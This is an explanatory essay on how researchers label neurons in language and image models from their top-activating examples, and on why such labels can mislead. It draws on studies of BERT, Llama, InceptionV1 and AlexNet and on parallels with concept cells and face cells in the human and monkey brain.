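These labels averaged a score of 0.61 on a sample of 100 neurons, with one pole chosen at random for each, compared with 0.55 for labels written by a human expert. The two poles of a neuron often had related meanings, as in the neuron with eastern places at one pole and the Pacific Northwest at the other. A labeller who saw only the positive examples would describe this neuron as responding to the east and miss what the two poles have in common.

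A unit's most negative activations are likely to matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes of activation, and distinct features also suppress many neurons in the visual cortex. But the inputs at the negative extreme needn't share a single meaning. Labelling the two extremes separately lets a researcher report a clear pattern at one without inventing a pattern for the other.

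### The "John" neuron

Labelling each pole separately may still leave out what a neuron contributes. In an Anthropic post from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, from Choi and colleagues' database, doesn't mention John.

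The sign of the neuron's activation is part of the explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by one fixed vector **w**. An activation of −3 therefore adds −3**w**, or three times the opposite vector, −**w**. For this neuron, −**w** stands for "John".

The gate is positive only when the neuron's activation is negative. Any positive activation must therefore come from a negative gate and a negative second signal, which tends to give small values. Treating negative activations as silence would discard the neuron's strongest contributions.

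Reading the negative examples might not be enough either. The neuron acts just before the model produces "John", so the name need not appear in the text that activates it. Passages about password crackers and the Gospels look unrelated, so a labeller could reasonably call the neuron polysemantic. The connection is obvious only from the next word or from the vector the neuron adds.

The existing description may still be correct, because it is meant to describe when the neuron is active, not what it contributes. One neuron chosen as an illustration can't show how common this problem is, but it does show that a puzzling list of inputs may have a simple explanation in the neuron's output.

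### When silence is informative

Labellers would learn little from reading large numbers of silent inputs. In the million-feature autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested, about 107 features are active on an average token, so a typical feature is silent on 99.99% of tokens. When the "mathematics" feature is silent on a recipe, a labeller learns almost nothing, because nearly every possible label predicts that result.

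A silent input is much more informative when a researcher tested it because it fits a label, as in a positive hypothesis test. So it is reasonable to start with active inputs and add only silent ones that fit some plausible label. Labels made this way can be useful even when incomplete. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text partly by their top-activating passages and automated descriptions. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

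Researchers can also compare silent inputs by the score a feature had before it was set to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature that just missed the cutoff and one that was nowhere near it both have an activation of zero, but their scores differ. The silent inputs with the highest scores are worth examining as near misses, though they won't reveal every case where a feature is silent on text that fits its label. When a specific feature has absorbed part of a general one, training may have pushed the general feature's score far below the cutoff, so a researcher would still need to test texts chosen because they fit the label.

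The argument that silence is the default is much weaker for gated neurons, because their activations are seldom exactly zero. The "again" neuron has a positive gate and a negative second signal on about two-thirds of tokens, so its activation is usually negative. A labeller can record the lowest activations and the sign of each gate in the same run through the corpus that finds the highest activations.

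## Rarer meanings hidden below the top examples

A label can also leave out inputs that clearly activate the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is above zero on 10,000 snippets in a corpus. Of these, 9,500 contain citations, with activations as high as 10. The other 500 are recipes, with activations no higher than 4. The top 20 examples all contain citations, so the labeller writes "citations" and never sees a recipe. Recipes are a tail meaning of this unit, a kind of input that activates the unit but is rare, or activates it too weakly to appear among its top examples.

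### Second meanings, broad meanings and noise

If the other 500 snippets had contained patent numbers and the names of court cases, the unit might have one broad meaning, such as "references to documents". But a broader label is only an improvement if the unit is also active on the other inputs the label covers. "Structured text with numbers" fits both citations and recipes, but it also fits invoices and bus timetables. If the unit is inactive on those, the broader label raises recall but lowers precision, and it is more accurate to say the unit has two meanings.

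The 500 snippets could also have been noise. If a unit sometimes rises above zero at random, the snippets that don't fit its label will look like a random sample of the corpus. To check this, a labeller can compare how common recipes are among active snippets without citations and among all snippets without citations. If recipes make up 10% of the first group but only 0.1% of the second, they are 100 times as common as they would be if the activations were noise.

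A meaning may also be missing because the corpus contains no examples of it. If a unit responds to recipes but the corpus consists of court judgments, even someone who reads every active snippet won't find a recipe, and only adding other kinds of text will help. Some meanings may appear only in texts that nobody has thought to collect.

### How many examples it takes

In the invented corpus, no recipe can reach the top 20 if the 20th highest activation is above 4, whether the corpus contains 500 active recipes or 500,000.

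In practice, the activations for the two meanings will often overlap. Suppose that 190 of the 9,500 citations and one of the 500 recipes have activations above 9. Recipes are then 5% of the active snippets but only about 0.5% of those above 9. If that one recipe is equally likely to have any rank among these 191 snippets, it has about a 10% chance of being in the top 20.

Drawing examples at random from all the active inputs removes the effect of strength, but rare meanings are still easy to miss. If a meaning makes up a share *p* of the active inputs, the chance that *n* random examples all miss it is

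(1 − p)ⁿ

A meaning that appears in 5% of examples has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of being absent from a sample of 20. The last two columns of the table give the number of examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the meaning at least once or at least three times. The higher threshold is useful because a labeller may dismiss a single odd example as noise.

| Share of active inputs | Chance that 20 examples miss it | Examples needed to see it once | Examples needed to see it three times |
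|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 | 6,294 |

Even if 20 random examples all fit the label, the unit may still have rarer meanings. By the same formula, if 14% of the active inputs didn't fit the label, all 20 examples would still fit it about 5% of the time.

Sampling separately at each level of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did with 11 equal intervals, can make a rare meaning easier to find. Suppose a meaning makes up 1% of all active inputs but half of those in one interval. Drawing five examples from each interval, 55 in total, would miss it about 3% of the time, while drawing 55 at random from all active inputs would miss it 58% of the time. But if the meaning makes up 1% of every interval, sampling by interval is no better than sampling at random.

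Another option is to have a language model judge a large random sample and remove the examples that fit the existing label. If 950 of 1,000 active snippets contain citations and 10 have a rare second meaning, this leaves 50 snippets, a fifth of which have the second meaning. A person who reads 20 of those 50 will almost certainly see it. The method takes 1,000 judgements per unit, which is a lot to repeat across hundreds of thousands of neurons but reasonable for the few that someone plans to rely on.

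### One neuron in three corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus. They studied BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a special marker token, which serve as a summary of the sentence. They call each number a neuron, although it is part of the layer's output, whereas the neurons that later projects label are inside the layer.

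Three corpora gave three different pictures of neuron 221:

| Corpus | Sentences | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or case |

Each of these patterns is clear enough to become a label. A labeller who saw only the Quora questions would probably have chosen "song titles" as the label and had no reason to look further.

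Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested whether neuron 221 was unusual. They added a fourth corpus, also from Wikipedia, and had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

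| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns in the top sentences far more often than in random sentences. But random directions through the same space usually produced a pattern too, as often as neurons did, so a readable pattern in the top ten is poor evidence that a unit was built to detect it. Neurons had an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

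One of three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy using only BERT's 768 numbers, so the four corpora, and therefore their top sentences, mostly occupy different regions of the space.

Combining the corpora would not have solved the problem. The researchers compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence from the other. A labeller who merged those two corpora and read the top ten would see sentences from only one of them. The pattern from the other corpus would be in the merged data but ranked below the top ten, so the label would not change.

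The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. For example, sentences about mathematics may form a cluster even if sentences don't become steadily more mathematical along any direction. The top sentences in sets with a pattern resembled one another as close neighbours do, more than those in sets without one, which supports this explanation.

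A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top examples for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. But the changing patterns persisted after the most isolated 1% or 10% of sentences were removed, so these outliers do not fully explain them.

The third explanation is that annotators see patterns that aren't there. In 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, at least one annotator reported a pattern. The annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

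BERT's neurons may still have stable meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. In any single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora, but this is still far more than expected by chance. Most of the words were ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and "she", which a labeller wouldn't guess from ten sentences about songs. Top examples also can't show that a word becomes steadily less common as activation rises. In the Quora questions, "quick" follows this pattern for neuron 275, so it is rarest in the examples a labeller would read.

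The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron probably overstates the number of meanings. BERT's 768 numbers have no natural "off" value, so every neuron has ten top examples in every corpus, even one that contains nothing the neuron responds to. The main recommendation, to test a label on several corpora before trusting it, still holds for any kind of unit.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Findings like these led many researchers to give up on labelling neurons directly. One reason Shone and Dunlap list is that explanations change with the dataset. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". A well-known example of the problem is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

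Cammarata, who helped make this example well known, now thinks the field misread it. A Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the neuron as responding to V shapes, including flames, car fronts, the pointed faces of foxes and the spray from a fireboat. Its negative pole responds to round things, such as balls and wheels. On this reading, cats and cars are two examples of one broad meaning.

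The original mistake was partly a selection effect. Researchers had used a program that adjusts an image to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. The network's training photographs contained many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur, and researchers concluded that the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team made the program follow the path of activations that real images produce, and examined what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it.

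In a related example, a car signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Researchers had taken this as evidence of superposition, the theory that a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts seldom occur together. According to 高, the new analysis found that these neurons detect left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs had dominated the images that researchers produced for these neurons because the training data contained far more dogs than cars.

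"V shapes" is a better label than "cats and cars" only if it makes better predictions. If it is right, a plain chevron should activate the neuron, and a cat's face turned to hide the V should not. The label needs such tests because a labeller can find an abstract property shared by almost any two things. Cats' faces and car fronts also share two bright round spots and left-right symmetry. The foxes and flames favour the V shape over these alternatives, since flames lack paired bright spots and have little symmetry.

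Cammarata attributes many of the remaining puzzles to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's meaning extends to related meanings during training, and those extend to others in turn. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the final phrase doesn't contain "iy" and looks unrelated to it.

Suppose a neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". The "diy" examples are important evidence because they connect the other two meanings. If they make up 5% of the neuron's active inputs, a labeller who reads 20 random active inputs has a 36% chance of missing them, and could then see "iy" and "do it yourself" with nothing to connect them. An incomplete sample can therefore make a neuron look more or less polysemantic than it is. Even if the labeller knows how the meanings are connected, "iy" is not a complete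 label, because nobody could use it to predict activity on "do it yourself".

高 also describes an attempt to force unrelated meanings together. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated things, this should have produced incoherent mixtures. Instead, all ten neurons were readable, but they responded to a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten earlier neurons that each detected curves at a particular angle. This is good evidence about an early layer that handles simple shapes. It may not carry over to names, facts and phrases in a language model, which have less obvious ways to merge.

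### Four ways to count meanings

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in language models have one main job. In 2023, OpenAI's labelling project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the two figures also measure different things. The 90% figure is based on judgements about how many jobs a pole has, and the 1.7% figure on how well machine-written labels predicted the activations of whole neurons.

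The share with one main job is also higher when counting poles than when counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main job in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons will still have two main jobs, one at each pole.

Tigges and colleagues instead trace which earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate and which later ones use its output, then group its activations by these connections. They call each group a mode, and their finding that most neurons have one main role comes from counting these modes. They treat the similarity of the texts in a mode as secondary, so two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way.

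One example is a neuron that usually activates on Colorado and, in rare cases, on tornadoes. People could disagree about whether this is a second meaning, since tornadoes are common in eastern Colorado and both words end in "ado". Grouping by connections avoids some of that disagreement because it depends on what the network does, not on whether a reader can think of a link.

Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure, for two unrelated concepts at once, describes a neuron's output. It is a share of sampled activations, so it doesn't mean that only 1% of neurons have unrelated meanings. Texts that look unrelated can also lead to the same contribution, as with the "John" neuron.

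| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Patterns in the top ten sentences from four corpora | About 2.5 per neuron |
| Cammarata | Main jobs of each pole | One for roughly 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Groups of activations with the same connections | One, or one dominant group, for most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

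All four results could be true of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's positive pole is active on 950 passages about Colorado and 50 about tornadoes in other states. Someone who reads its top examples in a travel corpus and then in a weather corpus will find two patterns. An audit of its main jobs will probably find only one. Tracing its connections may reveal two modes, one of them dominant. If no single activation contributes both Colorado and tornadoes, the neuron adds nothing to the count of mixed contributions.

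The three estimates from 2026 are therefore good evidence that most neurons have a main meaning, but they provide much less evidence about how many have a rare one. A mode that accounts for 1% of a neuron's activations usually contributes a small share of its total effect, even if it is essential on the few texts where it occurs. The ablation results have the same limitation, because they average over ordinary text.

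A description can predict a neuron's activations well and still miss a rare meaning. Tigges and colleagues report that a model using their descriptions can tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. If half the passages in such a test activate the neuron, missing a meaning that accounts for 5% of those passages would lower accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, and missing one that accounts for 1% would lower it by at most half a point.

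### Objections to the optimistic view

The argument over Cammarata's essay went well beyond the number of meanings per neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the objections that *MIT Technology Review* collected in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside the best models that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

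Potts's first objection has weakened since October. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and its 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. In November, Tigges and colleagues published measurements to support the general claim that neurons are readable, although their detailed results come from one model. testingthewaters thinks at least some of this work will transfer to other models but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check it on models with secret designs.

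Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because labelling a neuron is a small part of understanding a model. If 90% of the 286,000 or so neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on each token had an accurate label, more than 28,000 would still lack one, and the labels wouldn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata partly agreed, saying that some people had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

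The essay describes any single score for a network as a rough guide, but the 90% figure can be tested, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so. Twenty random examples per pole would be enough to check whether most poles have one main meaning. To count how many also have an unrelated meaning that makes up 1% of their activity, the study would need about 300 examples per pole, which would make such a meaning likely to appear at least once.

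## Highly selective brain cells and the limits of small stimulus sets

A program can search millions of tokens for the less common kinds of input that activate a unit, but a neuroscientist recording from a person's brain often has only about half an hour, enough to show around 100 pictures several times each. Some of the best-known findings about single brain cells come from sets of this size, and neuroscientists have argued for two decades about what else those cells respond to.

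### Finding a cell for one celebrity

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. These electrodes gave the researchers access to the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory that includes the hippocampus.

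In a first screening session, each patient looked at an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, each shown six times for one second each time. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers choose such pictures to suit the patient, often including relatives and friends, because these cells respond more readily to things that matter to the person. A cell counted as responding if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its average baseline, with at least two spikes. Within a few hours, the researchers showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had evoked a response in any cell.

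In these follow-up sessions, 132 of 993 cells responded to at least one picture, though many of these cells were small groups of neurons whose spikes the researchers couldn't separate. One cell in the hippocampus fired about five spikes when the patient saw any of seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and almost none for most of the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman.

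A third recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. This suggests that the response depended on what the patient thought the building was. In all, 51 of the 132 cells responded consistently to different pictures of a particular person, animal, place or object.

Showing more pictures of Aniston is a positive hypothesis test, so it can reveal only that the label "Jennifer Aniston" is too broad. For example, the cell did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Evidence about whether the cell responds to other people comes mostly from the screening session, which includes the widest range of pictured subjects but covers only about 100 of the thousands a patient would recognise.

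### What one response in a hundred implies

A grandmother cell is a brain cell that would respond to only one person or object, such as your grandmother. *The Value of Failure in Science* describes how popular reports about the "Jennifer Aniston cell" revived this idea. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not endorse it, for three reasons. Some of their cells responded to more than one person or object. They had tested only a tiny fraction of what each patient might recognise. And if each cell responded to only one person or object, they would have been unlikely to find what activated so many cells in such a short time.

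The second reason is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a cell responds to a share *a* of the objects a patient knows, and researchers show *S* of those objects, chosen at random. The chance that it responds to none of them is (1 − a)ˢ, by the same formula as for missing a unit's rare meaning. The chance that it responds to exactly one is

S × a × (1 − a)ˢ⁻¹

If *a* is 0.5% and *S* is 100, the cell responds to none of the objects 60.6% of the time and to exactly one 30.4% of the time. It responds to at least one object 39.4% of the time, and in 77% of those cases (30.4/39.4) to exactly one. If a patient knows 20,000 objects, 100 of them would activate this cell, but when the cell responds, the researchers will usually see only one of them and may conclude they have found a single-person cell.

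| Objects that activate the cell, out of 20,000 | Share of all objects | Chance of any response to 100 pictures | If it responds, chance of exactly one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% | 77% |
| 200 | 1% | 63% | 58% |
| 800 | 4% | 98% | 7% |

If a cell responds to only one of 100 pictures, that is good evidence that it is selective. But we can't tell from this whether the cell responds to one object or to 20.

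In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated *a*, which they call sparseness, from 1,425 cells in 11 patients. They assumed all the cells had the same sparseness and used Bayes' theorem to find the values that best explained the responses in each session. Their average estimate was 0.54%, with a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell with the average sparseness would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. The region has roughly a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about five million.

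Waydo and colleagues then calculated that, under this estimate, 15.9 cells would respond to 17.9 pictures between them in a typical session with 42 cells and 88 pictures. In the recordings, an average of 7.9 cells responded to 16.4 pictures. They thought the model agreed well with the data, but it predicted twice as many responsive cells as they found. The recorded responses were concentrated in fewer cells, as you would expect if some cells respond to many pictures and most respond to very few.

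### Cells that never respond

Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argued that the assumption of equal sparseness had ruled out grandmother cells from the start. They also pointed to a selection effect that works in the opposite direction from the one in the table. An electrode has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify one to five. The others produce no detectable spikes during the session. If many of these silent neurons respond only to things that nobody showed the patient, the sample of responding cells contains too few of the most selective ones.

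A hypothetical population shows how large this bias can be. Suppose there are 20,000 objects and 10,000 cells, of which 500 each respond to 4% of the objects and the other 9,500 each respond to only one. After 100 pictures, about 492 of the first group will have responded, but only 47 of the second. The single-object cells make up 95% of the population but only 9% of the cells that responded. The average sparseness is about 0.2%, so a researcher who assumed that all the cells were alike would conclude that each responds to about 40 objects, when each actually responds to either 800 or one.

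Using the figures published in 2005, Collins and Jin estimated that under 5% of the detected cells respond to about 4% of pictures and the rest to about 0.02%. They then assumed that about 30 neurons were within range for every one detected. In that case, the more selective cells could each respond to as few as one category in 100,000, which is low enough for a grandmother cell.

One weakness of Collins and Jin's calculation is that it assumes the 51 consistent cells had each responded to one picture during screening. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had counted those cells in the follow-up sessions, and eight of them responded to two different people or objects. The large allowance for silent neurons is also uncertain. Waydo and colleagues had already cited silent neurons as a reason to treat their own estimate as an upper bound, but noted that nobody knows why these neurons are silent. Some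 may have nothing to do with recognising objects.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, used better data from another group, which had published how many of about 97 pictures each of 1,194 cells in the hippocampus responded to. They fitted one model in which all cells have the same sparseness and another with two groups of cells. The predicted numbers in the table follow from their fitted values.

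| | No pictures | One picture | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cells | 1,019 | 113 | 62 |
| Predicted if all cells respond to 0.26% of pictures | about 930 | about 235 | about 30 |
| Predicted if 6% of cells respond to 2.6% and 94% respond to 0.1% | about 1,020 | about 115 | about 60 |

The model with one kind of cell predicts twice as many cells that respond to only one picture as the researchers found, and half as many that respond to several. The model with two kinds fits the hippocampus and a neighbouring area well, but fits the parahippocampal cortex poorly. This confirms the earlier reply's point that a single average doesn't show how much cells differ. In the model, the responsive cells that researchers describe are far less selective on average than the recorded cells as a whole.

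The same results count against grandmother cells. If every hippocampal cell responded to one object out of 20,000, only about six of the 1,194 would have responded to any picture, but 175 did. More cells may respond to familiar people than to other objects, which would raise the expected number, but probably not to 175. Most of the 113 cells that responded to only one picture belong to the highly selective group in the model, and a cell that responds to 0.1% of 20,000 objects responds to 20 of them.

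Magyar and Collins accept that even this sparseness is too high for cells that each stand for one concept. They write the relationship as

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

After correction for recordings that mix several neurons, sparseness in the highly selective group fell to about 0.06%. If a person has a million concepts, counting individual memories, then the number of concepts each cell responds to multiplied by the number a picture activates is 600. Each cell could respond to 600 concepts while a picture activates one, or to one concept while a picture activates 600, or both numbers could be somewhere in between. A picture of Aniston might activate memories of a particular episode or of the people she worked with. Researchers later found that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series. The label "Jennifer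 Aniston" may therefore describe the picture that led researchers to the cell rather than the concept that activates it.

A cell may not belong permanently to one of the two groups either. Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell that hardly ever responds to famous people could respond to many pieces of music, and vice versa. A cell's apparent selectivity would then depend on the type of stimuli as well as how many were shown, much as a unit's label can depend on the corpus.

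### Several objects or one

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, found that 28% of neurons in the hippocampus encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30% and 19%. They concluded that, during realistic viewing, typical neurons in these regions code for a considerable range of objects from several categories. In the counts that Magyar and Collins used, fewer hippocampal cells responded to several pictures (5%) than to only one (9%).

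The definition of a response can account for part of such a difference. When Waydo and colleagues lowered their threshold from five standard deviations above baseline to three, their average estimate of sparseness rose from 0.54% to 1.2%. A lower threshold picks up more weak responses but also more random changes in firing.

Another measure, which Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls developed, avoids a threshold. If *rᵢ* is a cell's firing rate for picture *i*, the measure is

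(average of rᵢ)² / average of rᵢ²

The Treves–Rolls measure equals 1 if the cell fires equally for every picture and 1/*n* if it fires for only one of *n* pictures. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes for one picture and one spike for each of 99 others. Its score is 1.09²/1.99, or about 60%, which makes it look unselective. With a threshold of five spikes, the same cell responds to 1% of pictures. Magyar and Collins argue that the Treves–Rolls measure can mostly reflect the many low responses and so obscure a rare high one that other neurons could easily use. The thresholded measure, however, discards any information in the low responses.

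Studies of whole groups of cells also support distributed coding, in which the brain identifies an object from the combined activity of many cells. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the combined activity could recognise the category of pictures not used in training. This would be hard to explain if each cell responded to one subject and carried no information about related ones.

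Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, suggest how a cell could be selective without representing a single object. They used activity in the visual cortex to arrange objects in a space where related objects lie close together, and found that cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to objects in particular regions of that space. If only one picture in an experiment falls in a cell's region, the cell will seem to respond to that object alone.

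However, those who think some cells are highly selective can point to how little the responses vary. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each picture 30 times instead of six so that they could compare responses to different pictures of the same person. They also presented the person's written and spoken name. Of 450 recorded units, 35 responded to at least one identity.

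These cells mostly responded at close to full strength or not at all, without the graded tuning curves found in visual cortex. Responses to two pictures of the same person differed significantly in strength in only 20% of pairs. For 7 of the 35 cells, a program could identify which picture of a person the patient was looking at from the number of spikes. Responses to a person's picture and name differed more often, in just over a third of pairs. Rey and colleagues argue that the cells mostly leave out visual detail, which would be useful for storing memories about a person rather than a particular view of them.

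All-or-nothing cells give few weak responses that a researcher could overlook, but they make it no easier to rule out a second person. Rey and colleagues also looked at cells that responded to pictures of two different people and found significant differences in strength in only 14% of pairs, so the second person usually evoked about as strong a response as the first. If a researcher misses the second person, it is usually because that person's picture was never in the set, and changing the threshold would not help. Seven of the 35 cells responded to more than one identity, although a session could include as few as four identities.

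### Face cells and their weaker responses

Monkeys have clusters of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that respond more to faces than to other objects. Neuroscientists call these cells face cells and have studied them almost entirely with pictures of faces. Researchers make the same kind of selection when they label a neural network unit from the inputs that activate it most, because the strongest responses determine both the label and the later tests.

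Vinken, Prince and colleagues instead examined how cells in and around these clusters responded to hundreds of non-face objects, in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (2023). The responses were graded, so a cell might respond more to one object than another even if it responded less to both than to faces. The pattern of these responses predicted how strongly the cell preferred faces, and colour and simple shape properties did not explain this relationship. The pattern also provided information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

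If "face" were a complete description, a cell's preferences among non-face objects should not predict how much it prefers faces. The result suggests that these cells respond to visual features that faces have to a greater degree than other objects do. Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022) similarly note that face cells respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes. A researcher who dismissed these weak responses as noise would lose the best clue to what the features are.

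Newer evidence partly restores the original label. Shi, Tsao and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested whether a model trained on a cell's responses to non-face objects could predict its responses to faces. They repeated the comparison for each 20-millisecond interval, according to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*. At first, the cells weighted features similarly for faces and objects. They then switched to different weights in roughly 20 milliseconds when the picture was a face, but kept the original weights when it was an object.

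According to The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, faces that the researchers reconstructed from later responses contained more information about identity than faces reconstructed from earlier responses. Weak responses to objects therefore help explain how a face cell detects a face, but they are a poor guide to how it distinguishes one face from another. A label based on a cell's total firing would mix the two stages.

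### The same measures in artificial networks

Researchers have reported highly selective units in image networks as well as in brains. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported that the middle layers of two networks contained many units they described as object detectors. Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity, including some from research on brains and human perception. They focused mainly on AlexNet, a widely studied network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

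One measure of selectivity is the share of a unit's top-activating images that belong to a single class. Zhou and colleagues call it precision, although it estimates the label's recall, and only from the strongest activations. Signal-detection measures instead use all the images. The hit rate is the share of images in the class that activate the unit above a set threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other images that do.

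To see how far these can diverge, suppose a collection has 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, and a unit's 100 highest activations are all on images of butterflies. At an activation threshold of 5, the unit is active on 500 of the 1,000 butterfly images and on 9,990 of the 999,000 other images.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies among the top 100 images | 100 / 100 | 100% |
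| Hit rate | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 9,990 / 999,000 | 1% |
| Butterflies among all active images | 500 / 10,490 | 5% |

The unit misses half the butterflies, and 95% of the images that activate it show something else, yet it is a perfect butterfly detector by the first measure. The other images outnumber butterflies by 999 to one, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces far more false alarms than hits.

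A second common measure finds the class with the highest average activation, μ₁, and compares it with the average over all the other images, μ₂:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

This score includes every image but can still be high when a unit responds strongly to a second class. If a unit averages 10 on butterflies, 9 on moths and 0.1 on each of the other 998 classes, μ₂ is only 0.11 and the score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The moths barely affect the score because they are one of the 999 classes averaged in μ₂.

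Gale and colleagues found that both measures overstated selectivity. Even the highest-scoring units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both when treated as detectors of a class. They found the same problem in units that researchers had described as object detectors in other networks, and concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their middle layers.

This conclusion is about the classes people used to sort the photographs. A unit that responded reliably to every V shape would have a poor hit rate for foxes and a high false-alarm rate from car fronts, so it would fail as a detector of either class. It could still have one clear meaning, which researchers could test by measuring hits and false alarms for V shapes instead.

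## How scoring methods inherit or correct the selection

The invented butterfly unit scored 100% on its 100 strongest images and 5% on all the images that activated it. A label's score can vary just as widely depending on the inputs used to test it, so two researchers can test the same label for the same unit and reach opposite conclusions.

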